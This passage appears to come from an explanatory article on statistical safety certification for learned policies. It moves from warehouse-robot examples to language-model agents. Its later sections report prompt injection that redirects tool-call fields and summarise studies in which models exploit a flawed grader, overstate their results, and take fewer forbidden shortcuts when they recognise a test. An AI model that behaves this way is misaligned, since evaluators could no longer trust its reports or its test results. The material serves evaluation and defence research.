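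Chandak and colleagues extend their band around the return distribution to both sudden and gradual changes. For a sudden change, such as giving a treatment developed for one demographic group to another, they widen the band by the largest shift they expect. This can lower the bound on a quantile sharply. In the earlier example, where the upper limits on the share of rounds were 2, 4 and 30 percent at returns of 40, 60 and 80, the lower bound on the 5 percent quantile was 60. Widening the band by 1 percentage point reduces that bound to 40, and widening it by 3 points reduces it to −100, the worst possible return.

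One method treats gradual change as a forecasting problem. Each logged run gives a noisy estimate of the share of runs with returns at or below a chosen value at that time. The method fits a smooth curve to these estimates, extends it to the next run, and uses the wild bootstrap, a resampling method, to put limits around the forecast. The limits are approximate, with an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of logged runs. They also depend on the trend continuing, so a forecast based on the gradual wear of a car's brakes would be wrong once a mechanic replaced them.

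One test of this used a simulated recommendation system in which users' interest in five items could change over 1,000 runs. The task was to predict, from the log, a new policy's return distribution on run 1,001. When interests stayed constant, both the ordinary band and the forecast roughly contained the true distribution, and the ordinary band was narrower. When interests changed, the ordinary band missed the true distribution, sometimes by a lot. The forecast was more accurate, though its band grew wider as interests fluctuated more.

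### New environments from a known family

A manufacturer may want a guarantee for untested buildings. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) treats each environment as a random draw from a family. Its algorithms train on some members of the family and give probabilistic guarantees for unseen members. If the manufacturer knew the exact share of bad rounds in each building it tested, the 59-run rule would apply to buildings. If 59 randomly chosen buildings all met the requirement, the manufacturer could be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the family meets it.

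Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the 2021 analysis assumes exact knowledge of performance in each environment, and their two-step bound removes that assumption. In their example of a family of environments, an agent must take five steps without slipping. The chance p of slipping at each step varies between environments, so the agent succeeds with probability (1 − p)⁵, which is 95.1 percent if p is 1 percent and 90.4 percent if p is 2 percent. A certificate covers new floors from the same family, but it no longer applies if the manufacturer starts selling to cold stores, where floors are twice as slippery. Schnitzer and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

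An older method tolerates some difference between the conditions of the test and those of use. In an example from *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018), obstacle size varies between environments. The bound on average cost stays valid for any other family of environments whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the tested one is at most 0.0819, which implies a total variation distance of at most about 0.20. The manufacturer still has to judge whether the cold stores are within that range.

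### When an average hides a dangerous minority

A policy can pass a test whose conditions match those of use and still be unsafe for some of the people it affects. Suppose 10 percent of the robot's rounds take place at night, when poor light makes 40 percent of them bad, while only 1 percent of daytime rounds are bad. The overall share of bad rounds is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40, or 4.9 percent, which meets the limit even though the policy is unsafe for the night staff.

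If at most a share L of all runs may be bad, and a group makes up a share p of all runs, then up to L/p of the group's runs can be bad. For the night shift, that is 50 percent. If a group makes up less than 5 percent of runs, all of its runs can be bad without exceeding the warehouse limit.

A policy can meet an overall limit while doing badly in a small group of rounds, and it may then break the limit if that group grows. If the operator extends the night shift to half of all rounds, the overall share of bad rounds rises to 20.5 percent, even though the robot performs as before in each shift. Separate limits for each group prevent this, because a policy that meets the limit in every group also meets it in any mixture of them. They don't protect against changes within a group, such as a new type of lamp on the night shift.

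An evaluator who accepts the policy only if it passes in every group needs no Bonferroni correction, because a policy that is unsafe in one group has at most a 5 percent chance of passing that group's test. But this rule also makes safe policies more likely to fail. With ten groups, 59 runs in each, and no bad runs allowed, a policy with 1 percent bad runs in every group has a 0.3 percent chance of passing all ten tests. Using 181 runs in each group and allowing up to four bad ones per group raises that chance to 69 percent, but requires 1,810 runs in total.

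### Separate limits in language-model tool calls

A July 2026 study of language-model agents measured this masking effect. These agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands with several fields. A call that sends an email, for example, has fields for the recipient, body and attachments. A web page or message that the agent reads may contain hidden text intended to redirect it. It may be fine for outside text to shape an email's body, but it should not determine the recipient.

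*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) assigns each field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A failure occurs when outside text changes a field against the user's wishes and the safety filter lets that field through. Target fields make up about 12 percent of all fields, so a 1 percent limit on failures across all fields allows failures in about 8 percent of target fields. On one benchmark, a filter with an overall limit of 10 percent had a failure rate of only 2.9 percent but let through every target field that was attacked.

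Their remedy is to give each role its own limit and its own cutoff.

1. A detector scores each field by how much more it resembles the outside text than the user's instructions.
2. For each role, the researchers collect n example fields and label the ones that outside text has corrupted.
3. They choose the highest cutoff for which (failures + 1) / (n + 1) is within the role's limit.
4. In use, the filter blocks any field that scores above the cutoff for its role, or replaces it with a trusted value.

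This controls the failure rate on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to meet all the limits simultaneously at a chosen confidence level.

The researchers replayed recorded actions of six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and randomly split the records into examples and test cases 20 times. The table compares the separate limits with a single limit for all fields.

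| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed if the filter rejects suspicious calls | Tasks completed if it restores trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One overall limit | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| A limit for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The separate limits stopped every attack in this comparison, but they interfered with almost a third of harmless fields. The task figures are estimates because a replay can't show how an agent would have responded to a blocked call.

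Separate cutoffs for each role also worked better than a single cutoff when conditions changed. Rahman and colleagues set the cutoffs on one set of models and attacks and applied them unchanged to eight other combinations, with a 2 percent limit on target fields. The separate cutoffs met the limit every time, while a single cutoff chosen by the same statistical method met it 57.5 percent of the time. In another test, with unfamiliar tools, the separate cutoffs succeeded in all 24 cases and the single cutoff in 12. A simpler method with a fixed cutoff for each role also met the limit every time in the first test and succeeded in 19 cases in the second, so most of the benefit came from separating the roles.

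The paper also proves the total variation rule for each role, but the rule was very conservative in practice. When the researchers gradually added noise to the detector, a fixed cutoff for each role kept the failure rate within 2 percent until the total variation distance reached about 0.41. At that distance, the rule's upper limit on the failure rate was over 40 percent. Setting new cutoffs at each stage kept the rate between 0.1 and 0.5 percent.

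Rare roles remain a problem because each set of examples contained at most 22 credential fields, and a 1 percent limit requires at least 99. The researchers therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands, which brings back some of the masking. No credential failures occurred, but there were only about 91 credential fields across all six models, enough to support a limit of about 3 percent.

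The limits also depend on how common attacks are. In these benchmarks, attackers targeted 85 to 94 percent of target fields. If they targeted only one field in 100, a 1 percent limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues offer a version that sets the cutoff using only fields under attack, which is the better choice for an operator who expects few attacks.

### Training against the test

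Developers can also invalidate a test through training. If the operator reuses the same 59 simulated rounds for every test and the engineers train a policy on them, the policy can memorize those rounds and pass every time. Using fresh rounds for each test prevents this, but it doesn't fix a score that omits something relevant to safety.

Suppose the warehouse score deducts points for dropped boxes but not for damaged contents. Engineers train the robot to raise its 5 percent quantile, and it learns to grip so tightly that it crushes boxes instead of dropping them. The bound from 100 fresh rounds may be correct, since fewer than 5 percent of rounds now score below 60, but customers still receive as many broken goods as before. Passing the test after such training is weaker evidence of anything the score doesn't measure. The operator can check for this problem with a second measure that isn't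 used in training, such as an inspection at the packing table. If the score improves but the inspection results don't, the score is no longer a good measure of safety.

Language models can show a similar gap. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark that tempts models to take forbidden shortcuts. The model took almost none in most environments and averaged about 10 percent overall, compared with about 30 percent for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task and seemed to overstate its results about as often as Opus 5.5. peralice describes these findings as very tentative. They could mean that the model's training had covered similar tests, or that the model recognised the benchmark as a test.

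### When a language model recognises a test

Unlike a typical warehouse robot, a language model may behave differently because someone is evaluating it. The same post reports that Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs in one environment, but in only 7 percent when the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate only fell from 57 to 53 percent. If real use resembles the first situation and the test resembles the second, the test understates Fable 5.2's failure rate by 27 percentage points. A 5 percent limit can't account for a shift that large, and more test runs would only make the estimate of the 7 percent rate more precise.

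Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 5 states that it is in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model identified the benchmark it was taking. The lab Neo Research found that Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated (Constantin, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, 2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that the rate of recognition in Chinese models rose from near zero to close to American levels within months.

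A model may recognise a test without changing what it does. Using interpretability tools on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that internal awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of how far, or in which direction, those choices moved. Without this, an evaluator can't use the 43 percent to work out how much to allow for the shift between test and use. Many of the choices may have been harmless, or the model may have behaved worse in the test than it would in use.

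The second possibility has been observed in practice. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from actual use at OpenAI. In the tests, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in use, so an evaluator relying on the tests would tend to reject safe models. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it what the test was meant to measure changed the rate substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The gap between tests and use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

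OpenAI has started to track this gap directly. An evaluator who has such a record for earlier models can use it to set the allowance s, although a new model may differ from its predecessors. If the gap could be 5 percentage points or more in the harmful direction, the evaluator can't certify a 5 percent limit from tests alone. They also need runs from monitored use, starting with tasks where a failure would do little harm.
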